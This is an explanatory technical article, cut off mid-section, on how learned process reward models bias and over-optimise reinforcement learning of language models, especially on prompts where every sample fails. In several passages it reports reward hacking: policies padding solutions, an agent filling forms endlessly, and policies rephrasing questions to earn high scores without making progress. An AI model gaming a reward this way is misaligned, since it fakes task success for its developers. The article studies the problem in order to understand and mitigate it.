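# Bias and over-optimisation when a learned process reward trains a language model, including on prompts where every sample fails

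## How a learned step score enters a policy update

A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that reads a language model's worked solution and gives each step a step score, which estimates how likely that step is to be correct or useful. Researchers use these scores to pick the best of many finished solutions, or as a reward in reinforcement learning, which scores a model's responses and updates the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Most of this work is on mathematics, because a program can compare final answers with known solutions, which lets researchers check whether higher step scores went with more correct answers.

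Process reward models (PRMs) make mistakes, some of which follow a pattern, and a language model that trains against PRM scores for long enough can raise its scores without solving any more problems. The risk is greatest on a prompt where every sampled answer is wrong, because the program that checks answers gives all the samples the same mark and only the step scores distinguish them.

### Four responses to one problem

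*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates step marking with a short algebra problem. The problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14.

The language model under training is called the policy, because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A training step starts by sampling a group of G responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses 64 responses per question, and *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses 8. The example below uses invented responses and scores. In it, G is 4 and each response has four steps: name the numerator and denominator, write the equation, clear the fractions, then solve and answer.

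| Response | What happens in it | Final answer | Outcome reward | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct throughout | 14 | 1 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90 |
| B | Step 3 expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.30, 0.40 |
| C | Step 1 makes the denominator 7 − 3x | 14/11 | 0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0.50 |
| D | Finds x = 14, then answers with the denominator | 35 | 0 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 |

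The outcome reward comes from an outcome check, a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. It doesn't check the steps before the answer, so a response that reached 14 through two mistakes that cancel would also earn 1. The step scores come from the PRM. In this example, the PRM scores A, B and C correctly but wrongly gives 0.80 to the last step of D, which answers a different question from the one asked. A wrong step or response that a reward model scores as right is called a false positive.

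### Where the step scores come from

A PRM learns its scores from solutions with labelled steps. In the usual set-up, it outputs a probability $r$ for each step, and the label $y$ is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-[y\log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)]$, summed over the steps. The meaning of the score therefore depends on how the labels define a good step.

Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and released the result as PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They favoured solutions that reached a wrong answer but that their current best PRM rated highly, reasoning that the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They also trained the PRM only on steps up to and including the first incorrect one. That choice matters little for ranking solutions,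 since one incorrect step is enough to make a solution wrong. It matters more if every step score becomes a reward, because the PRM has had no labels for the text that follows a mistake, and a wrong response may consist largely of such text.

Human marking is expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with an estimate of each step's quality, defined as the step's potential to lead to the correct answer. A second language model, the completer, writes N continuations from the step (N was 8), and a program checks the final answer of each one. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

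Step 3 of response B states the false equation 5x = 6x − 7. If seven of eight continuations keep the error and reach x = 7, while one redoes the expansion and gets the correct answer, 14, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1, the same as for a flawless step. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these fit a standard language-modelling pipeline. The opposite error arises on difficult problems, where a sound step gets 0 under either rule if the completer cannot solve the problem from any step.

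So the two kinds of label measure different things. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call them correctness and value in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, and point out that a logically correct step is not necessarily more likely to lead to the correct answer. An accurate estimate of value can still be a poor guide to whether the reasoning is correct.

### From rewards to an update

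Leave the step scores aside for a moment and train on the outcome check alone. The algorithm in most of the experiments discussed later is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. It converts the reward $r_i$ of response $i$ into an advantage, a signed weight that determines how strongly the update makes the response more or less likely:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

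The four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Response A gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and B, C and D each get (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Software that divides by three rather than four when it computes the standard deviation would give +1.5 and −0.5.) Every token (a word or word fragment) in a response gets that response's advantage.

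For each token, the training code divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that sampled it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. It averages the results over tokens and responses. Adjusting the policy to increase this average makes A's tokens more likely and the other responses' tokens less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio beyond a narrow band around 1, which limits how far a single batch can move the policy.

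The objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. This discourages large departures from the reference model, and *DeepSeekMath* describes such a penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimisation of a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04, as do Wang and colleagues. Agrawal and colleagues set it to zero, so not every run that uses a PRM has this protection.

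### Three places for the step scores

The simplest way to use the PRM, called PRM-as-outcome reward, is to combine a response's step scores into one number and train on that number instead of the outcome check. The combined score is usually the minimum, which rates a response by its worst step, or the product, which Lightman and colleagues interpret as the probability that every step is correct. With the minimum, the four responses get rewards of 0.90, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.80, which GRPO converts to advantages of about +1.15, −0.82, −1.15 and +0.82. The update therefore makes response D more likely even though it is wrong, whereas the outcome check would have made it less likely.

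A developer can instead keep the outcome reward and add weighted step scores to it. Adding half the minimum score gives rewards of 1.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.40, and the advantages become +1.69, −0.69, −0.78 and −0.23. The correct response again has by far the highest advantage. D is still penalised less than the other failed responses, which seems fair because it solved the equation.

But this depends on A being in the group. If a second copy of C replaces A, all four responses fail, so the outcome term is zero for all of them and the PRM scores alone determine their order. D's advantage rises to +1.71, almost what the correct response got from the outcome check in the original group. A smaller weight on the PRM score doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. When every response to a prompt fails (an all-fail prompt), the weight cancels, and 0.01 gives the same advantages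 as 0.5. For the same reason, tiny differences in score can have large effects. Four wrong responses with merged scores of 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.22 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41.

Some additive schemes behave differently. Posterior-GRPO, a code-generation method from Liu and colleagues, adds the process reward only when the program passes its tests, so the PRM has no influence on a prompt where every sample fails. Agrawal and colleagues instead tested adding a weighted outcome reward to each step score.

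The remaining option is to give each step its own advantage. The version in *DeepSeekMath* pools all the step scores of the group, which in the original example means sixteen numbers with a mean of 0.73 and a standard deviation of 0.26. It normalises each score with these two values, and then gives every token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end of the response:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \sum_{j \,\ge\, \mathrm{step}(t)} \frac{r_{i,j} - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

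Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in response $i$, $R$ is the whole pool, and step(t) is the step that contains token $t$. The four steps of response B get −1.25, −2.09, −2.94 and −1.28. The update pushes hardest against step 3, where the mistake is. The two sound steps before it also get negative values, because each step's sum includes the scores of the steps that follow. The steps of response D all get positive values (+2.60, +1.76, +0.91 and +0.26), so the false positive does harm here too.

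Agrawal and colleagues do these operations in the opposite order. For each step, they add up the raw scores from that step to the end, then subtract the group's average and divide by the standard deviation. They do this only on all-fail prompts and use the outcome check to score mixed groups. Wang and colleagues use an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which doesn't need a group. The PRM gives a reward at the end of each step, and a separately trained value model, which predicts future reward, provides the baseline that GRPO takes from the group's average.

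### What step scores promise, and what can go wrong

Adding a PRM is attractive for two reasons. First, it can assign credit to individual steps. The outcome check gives every token of D −0.58, including those in the three correct steps, whereas a good PRM would penalise only the last step. Second, it can provide a signal on prompts where every response fails. On those prompts, the outcome check gives all four responses a reward of zero, so subtracting the mean leaves every advantage at zero and provides no training signal.

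Early evidence supports the first of these. Wang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with step rewards. Its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. With a reward for the whole response, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. *DeepSeekMath* also reports better results from step-level than from response-level rewards, in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. In both comparisons, however, the reward for the whole response also came from a trained model. They show that a learned score can help more when it is spread over the steps, but not that it beats a program that checks the answer, which is the alternative a developer in mathematics has. Liu and colleagues, drawing on more studies, find the case for PRMs stronger in choosing among finished solutions than in reinforcement learning, where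 outcome rewards can do better.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that a process reward model (PRM) is a learned verifier, so it brings back the vulnerability to gaming that programmatic checks had removed for final answers. The policy update uses every PRM score as if it were correct, but the scores are estimates learned from imperfect labels. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong annotations in PRM800K at about 20%.

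Training a policy on a PRM differs from using the PRM to rank solutions. Lightman and colleagues used theirs only to choose among solutions from a fixed model. It picked a correct one on 78.2% of their test problems, and its lead over majority voting widened as the number of candidates grew. If such a PRM overrates a certain kind of wrong solution, some choices go wrong, but the fixed model doesn't produce that kind any more often. In training, each update makes the overrated kind more common in the next group, where the PRM overrates it again.

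The result can be over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a rising learned reward still goes with rising correctness. Plotting both against training time makes this visible. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) gives an example outside mathematics, in which a model learns to edit video through a series of tool calls. With a fixed weight on the process reward, that reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. By the end, 44.1% of the attempts broke off before delivering a result, against 0.3% in a run on the outcome reward alone. The paper attributes this to the process reward encouraging inspection and reflection, which were useful in moderation but eventually used up the interaction budget.

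Reward hacking is any behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, gives the example of a web agent that earns a reward for each step, so it fills in form fields forever and never submits the form. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues cite policies that pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. The two terms overlap but aren't synonyms. A policy can produce some hacked responses while its overall accuracy is still rising, and accuracy can start to fall before anyone has identified the behaviour responsible.

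Neither term covers every error in a step score. Suppose the PRM's errors were random, as likely to be too high as too low and unrelated to anything in the response. Response D might gain 0.1 in one group, and a similar response might lose 0.1 in the next. The average of $n$ independent errors shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so they would make learning slower and less steady but wouldn't push the policy consistently in a wrong direction. A bias is an error correlated with a feature the policy can readily produce, such as length, a confident tone or neatly numbered steps. More samples don't average a bias away, and they make it easier for the policy to learn to produce the feature that raises its score.

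The distinction between noise and bias is not sharp, because a PRM with fixed weights always gives the same text the same score. Its errors can look random across thousands of varied solutions. But once the policy's responses to a prompt have become nearly identical, the PRM repeats almost the same error in every group, so an error that was noise at the start of training acts as a bias.

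## What theory says about errors in the step score

### Which errors reach the update

Writing the score as a sum makes the difference between noise and bias exact. Let $s_i$ be the merged score that the PRM gives to response $i$. Let $v_i$ be its true value, meaning the score an error-free PRM would give it, and let $e_i$ be the error, so that $s_i = v_i + e_i$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

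$$s_i - \bar{s} = (v_i - \bar{v}) + (e_i - \bar{e}).$$

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, use this equation for language models that grade travel plans, but it holds for any learned score. An error matters only to the extent that it differs between responses in the same group. It helps to split the error further:

$$e_i = c + b f_i + n_i$$

The constant $c$ is an error shared by every response to the prompt, perhaps because the PRM scores all work on simple-looking algebra too high. The number $f_i$ measures a feature of the text, such as length or number of headings, and $b$ is the undeserved score the PRM adds per unit of that feature. The remainder, $n_i$, is noise with mean zero, independent across responses.

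We can treat responses B and C to the fraction problem, both wrong, as a group of two. B goes wrong two steps later than C, so we assume true values of 0.40 for B and 0.30 for C.

| Error in the score | Score of B | Score of C | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.30 | +1 |
| +0.20 on both | 0.60 | 0.50 | +1 |
| +0.15 on C, for its headings | 0.40 | 0.45 | −1 |
| Independent noise with standard deviation 0.10 | varies | varies | +1 in 76% of groups, −1 in 24% |

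The shared error cancels. The bonus for headings reverses the update, and does so every time these two responses meet. Noise reverses it in about a quarter of groups, but B's average advantage is still +0.52, so over many groups the policy moves towards B at roughly half the speed. (With two responses, GRPO's advantages are always +1 and −1, however small the gap. A bonus of 0.09 for the headings would have changed nothing. Larger groups respond more gradually.)

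The same split holds for the average update. Without the division by the standard deviation, training follows the slope of the policy's average score:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[s] = \nabla \mathbb{E}[v] + b\,\nabla \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The constant drops out because its gradient is zero, and the noise drops out because it averages zero for any text. The last term equals the update that deliberately rewarding length or headings would produce.

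Noise does more harm when the responses' true values are closer together. Zheng and colleagues consider a response whose true value is one standard deviation from the group's mean, and they assume independent, normally distributed errors. The probability that its advantage has the right sign is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}/(1-1/G)}$, where $G$ is the group size and SNR is the variance of the true values in the group divided by the variance of the errors. In a group of eight, this probability is 86% when the two variances are equal and 54% when the errors have a hundred times the variance of the true values. For eight wrong responses that all make much the same mistake, it may well be closer to 54%.

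Assuming independent noise is also optimistic. Zheng and colleagues took 60 travel plans and produced 55 rewritten versions of each, changing the order, wording or formatting but not the content. One of their judges, Gemini-3-Flash, gave an unchanged plan the same score on every repeat, yet its scores varied across the rewritten versions at every level of plan quality. From the scores alone, that variation would look like noise, but it came from the presentation, which a policy can learn to control. The judges were general-purpose models prompted to grade plans, so the effect may differ in size for PRMs.

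### What a KL penalty does with an undeserved score

The usual protection against errors of this kind is the KL penalty. For a single step, chosen after the same preceding text, the penalised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[s(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one step to another can't improve the objective, so $s(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$ must be the same for every step. Solving for $\pi$ gives

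$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{s(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Training to the optimum thus multiplies each step's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$ and rescales. A shared error again cancels, this time because it multiplies $Z$ by the same factor. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, point out that the odds between two steps depend only on the difference between their scores:

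$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(s(y_1) - s(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the PRM scores a wrong step 0.3 too high. The error multiplies the odds of that step by $e^{3}$, or about 20. If the step would have a probability of 5% under accurate scores, the error raises it to 51%. At the β of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the factor is about 1,800 and the probability is 99%.

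These figures describe the end point of the optimisation, and real runs usually stop well short of it. However, GRPO divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. This makes the penalty relatively weaker when the scores are close together, as they may be on a prompt where all the responses are wrong.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely. It also writes the learned reward as true utility plus error, and its result depends on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If the heavy tail comes from the error, that policy may be no more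 useful than the model before training.

The proof constructs the policy by choosing a large threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of all responses with a reward above $t$ to $k/t$, for some fixed $k$. These responses then contribute at least $k$ to the average reward, whatever the threshold. The divergence is roughly $k/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. With a heavy tail, these responses weren't very rare to begin with, so the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$ and the divergence shrinks towards zero as $t$ increases.

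A step score between 0 and 1 has no heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. They also looked for heavy tails in two ordinary reward models, neither of them a PRM, and both reward distributions looked light-tailed. They then searched adversarially for high-reward text. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, with a very large KL divergence.

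Even when the catastrophe is ruled out, the penalty may not be enough. Their positive theorem, in which true utility keeps rising as the penalty weakens, requires light tails and an error that is independent of true utility, and they say that independence seems not to hold in practice. In one of their counterexamples, true utility follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 get a random error with twice that standard deviation, and all others get none. The error averages zero at every level of utility, so it isn't biased in the ordinary sense. Yet almost all responses with extremely high scores are mediocre ones with a lucky error, and selecting for ever higher scores brings average utility back to zero. A PRM that scores clearly good work reliably but scores middling work with large random errors would have errors like these.

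### False positives and the best of N samples

So far an undeserved high score and an undeserved low one have been mirror images. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that they do unequal harm when a developer samples N responses and uses the reward model to pick one. In their theorem the reward model marks each response simply right or wrong, and the developer picks a response marked right. Let $p$ be the share of responses that are correct, and $a$ the share of wrong ones that the model marks right. If the model never rejects a correct response, then as N grows the probability of picking a correct one approaches

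$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}.$$

With enough samples, some will always be marked right, and this fraction is the share of those that are correct. More sampling can't raise this ceiling, which is low on a hard prompt. If $p = 0.05$ and $a = 0.69$, about the false-positive rate measured in the paper for the steps of a widely used PRM, the ceiling is 0.07, barely above the 0.05 from picking at random. The paper's retrained PRM had a false-positive rate of 0.47, which gives a ceiling of 0.10.

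If the model marks no wrong response as right but rejects a share $b$ of the correct ones, the probability of success still approaches 1 as the number of samples grows, but reaching a given accuracy takes more samples. With $p = 0.05$ and half the correct responses rejected, 128 samples give about a 96% probability of success, the same as 64 samples with a perfect model.

That asymmetry depends on setting one error rate to zero at a time. When both are nonzero, the paper's expression for the ceiling becomes $p(1-b)/[p(1-b) + (1-p)a]$, so false negatives lower it too. The retraining that cut false positives also raised the false-negative rate from 4% to 13%. With both rates included, the ceiling rises from 0.068 to 0.089, rather than from 0.071 to 0.101 as it would if false negatives were ignored.

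The theorem is about selecting among whole responses, and the measured rates are for steps, so applying it to step scores in training is an analogy. The KL formula makes the analogy exact in one idealised case. If the reward is 1 for a response marked right and 0 otherwise, and β is close to zero, the best policy samples from the reference model's responses but keeps only those marked right, so its accuracy equals the ceiling. A real run may not keep those responses in their original proportions. It can settle on a few of them, which may all be correct or all be false positives, so its accuracy can end up above or below the ceiling.

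### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Older work in reinforcement learning identified a kind of step reward that does no lasting harm even when it is wrong. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign a number called a potential, $\Phi$, to every state the learner can be in. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the steps written so far. The extra reward for a step is the change in potential,

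$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(\text{state after}) - \Phi(\text{state before}),$$

where γ discounts later rewards and is 1 in most language-model training. They proved that adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the set of best policies as it was. No other form of extra reward carries this guarantee unless one knows more about the task.

With γ = 1, the reason is that the changes cancel in a chain. Each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus, which leaves the potential of the end state minus that of the prompt. If every finished response has potential zero, the sum is the same for all responses to a prompt. Suppose a developer uses the step scores of responses C and D as potentials and gives the bare prompt 0.50:

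| Response | Potential after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Shaping rewards for steps 1 to 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20, 0.50, 0.60 | −0.30, +0.30, +0.10, −0.60 | −0.50 |
| D | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 | +0.45, 0, −0.05, −0.90 | −0.50 |

Rewards that are not based on a potential can change which policy is optimal. Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, the cyclist would have lost as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it.

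Summed PRM scores resemble the cyclist's reward because every score is positive, so each extra step raises the total. The four steps of the correct response A total 3.70, or 4.70 with an outcome reward of 1. A wrong response with ten harmless-looking steps at 0.80 each totals 8.00. Summing also brings back the shared error that subtracting the group's mean was supposed to remove. If the PRM overrates every step by 0.1, a four-step response gains 0.4 and a ten-step response gains 1.0, so a constant error favours longer responses.

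The guarantee holds however bad the potential is. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora explains why this is true for algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value. Shaping produces the same updates as using the potential as the initial estimate, so later experience corrects the errors a poor potential introduces.

The same guarantee means that shaping rewards can't favour one whole response over another on all-fail prompts. The outcome check gives C and D both zero, and their shaping rewards both total −0.50. A reward that ranks D above C no longer has the guarantee and is only as good as the PRM.

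### Rewarding progress instead of level

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, start from potentials but use them differently. Their step reward is the change in the probability of reaching the correct answer. They measure that probability with a second policy, the prover, which completes the solution from before and after the step. If $Q^{\mu}$ is the success rate of the prover $\mu$ after a step, the step's progress is

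$$A^{\mu} = Q^{\mu}(\text{after this step}) - Q^{\mu}(\text{after the previous step}).$$

In their derivation, the update weights each step by $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the success rate of the policy under training and α sets the strength of the progress term $A^{\mu}$. Each step gets credit for its own progress rather than the sum of everything that follows, so the changes don't cancel and two failed responses can get different weights. For the same reason, the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't apply to this update.

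The argument for scoring progress rather than level is that a level mixes the quality of a step with the quality of the steps before it. A step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position can still score higher than one that raises it by 0.20 from a poor position. The level can therefore mislead even when it is measured accurately. When Setlur and colleagues trained on $Q^{\mu}$ from strong provers, the policies learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a restated question as well as from anywhere else, so restating it received a high score without making progress.

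If the prover is the policy itself, the progress term only rescales the update that outcome rewards would give. Progress is close to zero for a weak prover, which fails from nearly every step, and for a very strong one, which succeeds from nearly every step. A best-of-K prover makes K attempts with the policy and keeps a correct one if there is any, so it succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^{\pi})^K$, where $Q^{\pi}$ is the policy's success rate after the step. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after one candidate step and 15% after another. The gap between the prover's success rates after the two steps is 0.10 for the policy itself, rises to 0.29 for K = 4, then falls to 0.19 for K = 32 and about 0.001 for K = 128. Where the policy's success rate is exactly zero, no K helps, and the prover has to come from a source other than the policy.

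Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the policy. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress values across the policy's candidate steps, and it shrinks when prover and policy disagree strongly about which steps are good. The proof assumes exact values for both prover and policy, but in practice they train a PRM to predict progress, and its predictions have errors. Progress is the difference between the values before and after a step, so a value error that persists across steps, such as a bonus for a confident tone, affects only the step where the tone first appears and cancels after that. Independent errors grow, because the difference of two equally noisy estimates has √2 times the standard deviation of either.

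Their experiments suggest that the idea can work despite these errors. With Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, training on outcomes plus predicted progress gave test accuracy more than 7% higher than training on outcomes alone, and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the samples. The gains continued even though the provers were fixed and the policy soon became stronger than them.

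### Noisy answer checks and the spread of rewards

The outcome check can be wrong too, for instance when it fails to parse a correct answer. Suppose it passes a share $a$ of wrong responses and fails a share $b$ of correct ones, and these rates don't depend on anything else about the response. A response with true outcome $v$ (1 or 0) then has an expected reward of $a + (1-a-b)v$. Subtracting the mean reward removes the constant $a$, and the gap between correct and wrong responses is multiplied by $1-a-b$. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, the average signal keeps its direction and loses 15% of its size. Zheng and colleagues, citing El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), note that noisy or corrupted rewards bias the gradient unless the developer corrects for them. In this simple case, a developer who knows both rates can correct the reward by subtracting $a$ and dividing by $1-a-b$.

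The average does not show what happens on hard prompts. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and $a$ is 0.05, the chance that the check passes at least one is 34%. When it passes exactly one, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65. These errors average out unless a particular answer format causes them, in which case they all push the policy towards that format.

Training can also be slow with a reward model that ranks every response correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount, including the true one, is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3. Reward variance is how widely the rewards differ among the responses the policy is likely to produce. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound doesn't depend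 on accuracy, the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate model if it gives all likely responses nearly equal rewards. It can also be fast with a model that gets almost every pair wrong, if that model gives one good response a much higher reward than the rest. Which reward model is better also depends on the policy, because the same model may give widely different rewards to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal rewards to another's.

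They checked this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter model on general instructions, using a strong reward model in place of human judgement as the true reward. Training on a perfectly accurate reward with its variance reduced to 0.11 raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. This advantage held only early in training. With a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

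An outcome check has no variance on an all-fail prompt, so the model learns nothing from it. A PRM's scores can vary there, but $\mathrm{Var}(s) = \mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(e) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,e)$, so errors contribute to the variance as readily as true differences do. Under GRPO's rescaling, a small variance doesn't stall training, even when it is mostly error. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. Because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward.

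## Why a prompt with no successful sample is hard to learn from

Under GRPO, the outcome check gives a learning signal on a prompt only when the group contains both a correct and a wrong response. How often a group lacks that mix depends on $p$, the probability that a single response passes the check. The responses in a group are independent samples, so all $G$ of them pass with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. A group therefore carries no outcome signal with probability

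$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The first term is large on prompts that the policy has already mastered, where a missing signal costs little. The second is large on hard prompts:

| Success rate $p$ | All fail, G = 8 | All fail, G = 16 | All fail, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

"All-fail" describes a sample of attempts and doesn't prove that the problem is beyond the policy. A policy that solves a problem one time in twenty fails all eight attempts in two groups out of three. At a success rate of 31%, all eight attempts still fail 5% of the time. With 64 attempts, a policy has the same 5% chance of failing them all if its success rate is 4.6%, so a larger group gives better evidence but still doesn't rule out an occasional success.

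A developer could wait for a success. With groups of eight, a prompt with $p$ = 5% produces a group with both correct and wrong responses about every third time it comes up, and a prompt with $p$ = 1% about every thirteenth time. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that GRPO's update on a prompt with $k$ correct responses equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and the wrong responses. This factor is 0.33 for one success in eight and reaches its maximum of 0.50 for an even split, so a lone success counts for about two thirds as much as an even split. But groups with no success give no update, so at $p$ = 5%, groups of eight deliver on average 54% of the update that very large groups would. Reaching 95% of that update takes 69 responses per prompt.

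When every sample for a prompt fails, a KL penalty still changes the policy, but only by pulling it back towards the reference model. Agrawal and colleagues warn that this pull can undo learning on hard prompts.

### How common all-fail prompts are

Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of prompts that earned no reward, both before and after one epoch (one pass through the training problems) of ordinary GRPO. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model, with eight responses per prompt. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, tracked the share of groups in which every response failed during a training run with 16 responses per prompt.

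| Policy | Training problems | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH, a harder set | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion parameters | MATH and Numina 1.5 | nearly 45% | about 35% |

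The shares fell even though all-fail groups contributed nothing to the reward-driven part of the update, so the improvement must have come from mixed groups on other prompts, or on the same prompt at another time. But the decline was slow, and on DAPO-MATH roughly four prompts in five still produced no reward after an epoch.

Chance also moves prompts in and out of the all-fail set. If every prompt in it had a success rate of 5%, a third of them would produce a correct response in the next group of eight without any training. An experiment that collects all-fail prompts once and trains on them therefore needs a control run to measure how many would appear to become solvable by chance.

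Bay and Yearick analysed the 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a public collection, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight responses would carry no signal, because the responses would be either all wrong or all right. The model failed all 64 attempts on only 4.0% of the problems and passed all 64 on 7.2%, so the other 33 percentage points come from problems it solved some of the time. On this collection, most groups without a signal therefore result from the small number of responses in each group.

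The figures for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are harder to explain this way. After training with GRPO, it solved 61.7% of a 500-problem MATH test set on a single attempt. If it fails all eight attempts on 39% of problems, it could average 62% only by getting nearly every attempt right on the rest. That would be surprising, since many Big-Math problems fall between these extremes. The comparison is only weak evidence because the test set and sampling settings differ from those used in training, but it suggests that the model fails on some of these prompts for reasons other than difficulty.

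A prompt may have no successful sample because its reference answer is wrong, so the check fails every correct response. Responses may also reach the length limit before they state an answer, and then they fail however good their reasoning is. Agrawal and colleagues allowed 512 tokens per response for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger one. The shares in the table don't separate these cases from real failures, so the number of prompts affected is unknown.

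Whether step scores can help depends on why every sample failed. If the reference answer is wrong, a good PRM would rank the correct responses highest and so correct the error. If the responses were cut off for length, a PRM may give every step a high score, and training on those scores would not train the policy to finish sooner.

### Ranking wrong answers

When every sample for a prompt fails and step scores supply the reward, the scores can only rank wrong responses against one another. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so unless all the scores are equal, at least one wrong response gets a positive advantage and the update makes it more likely.

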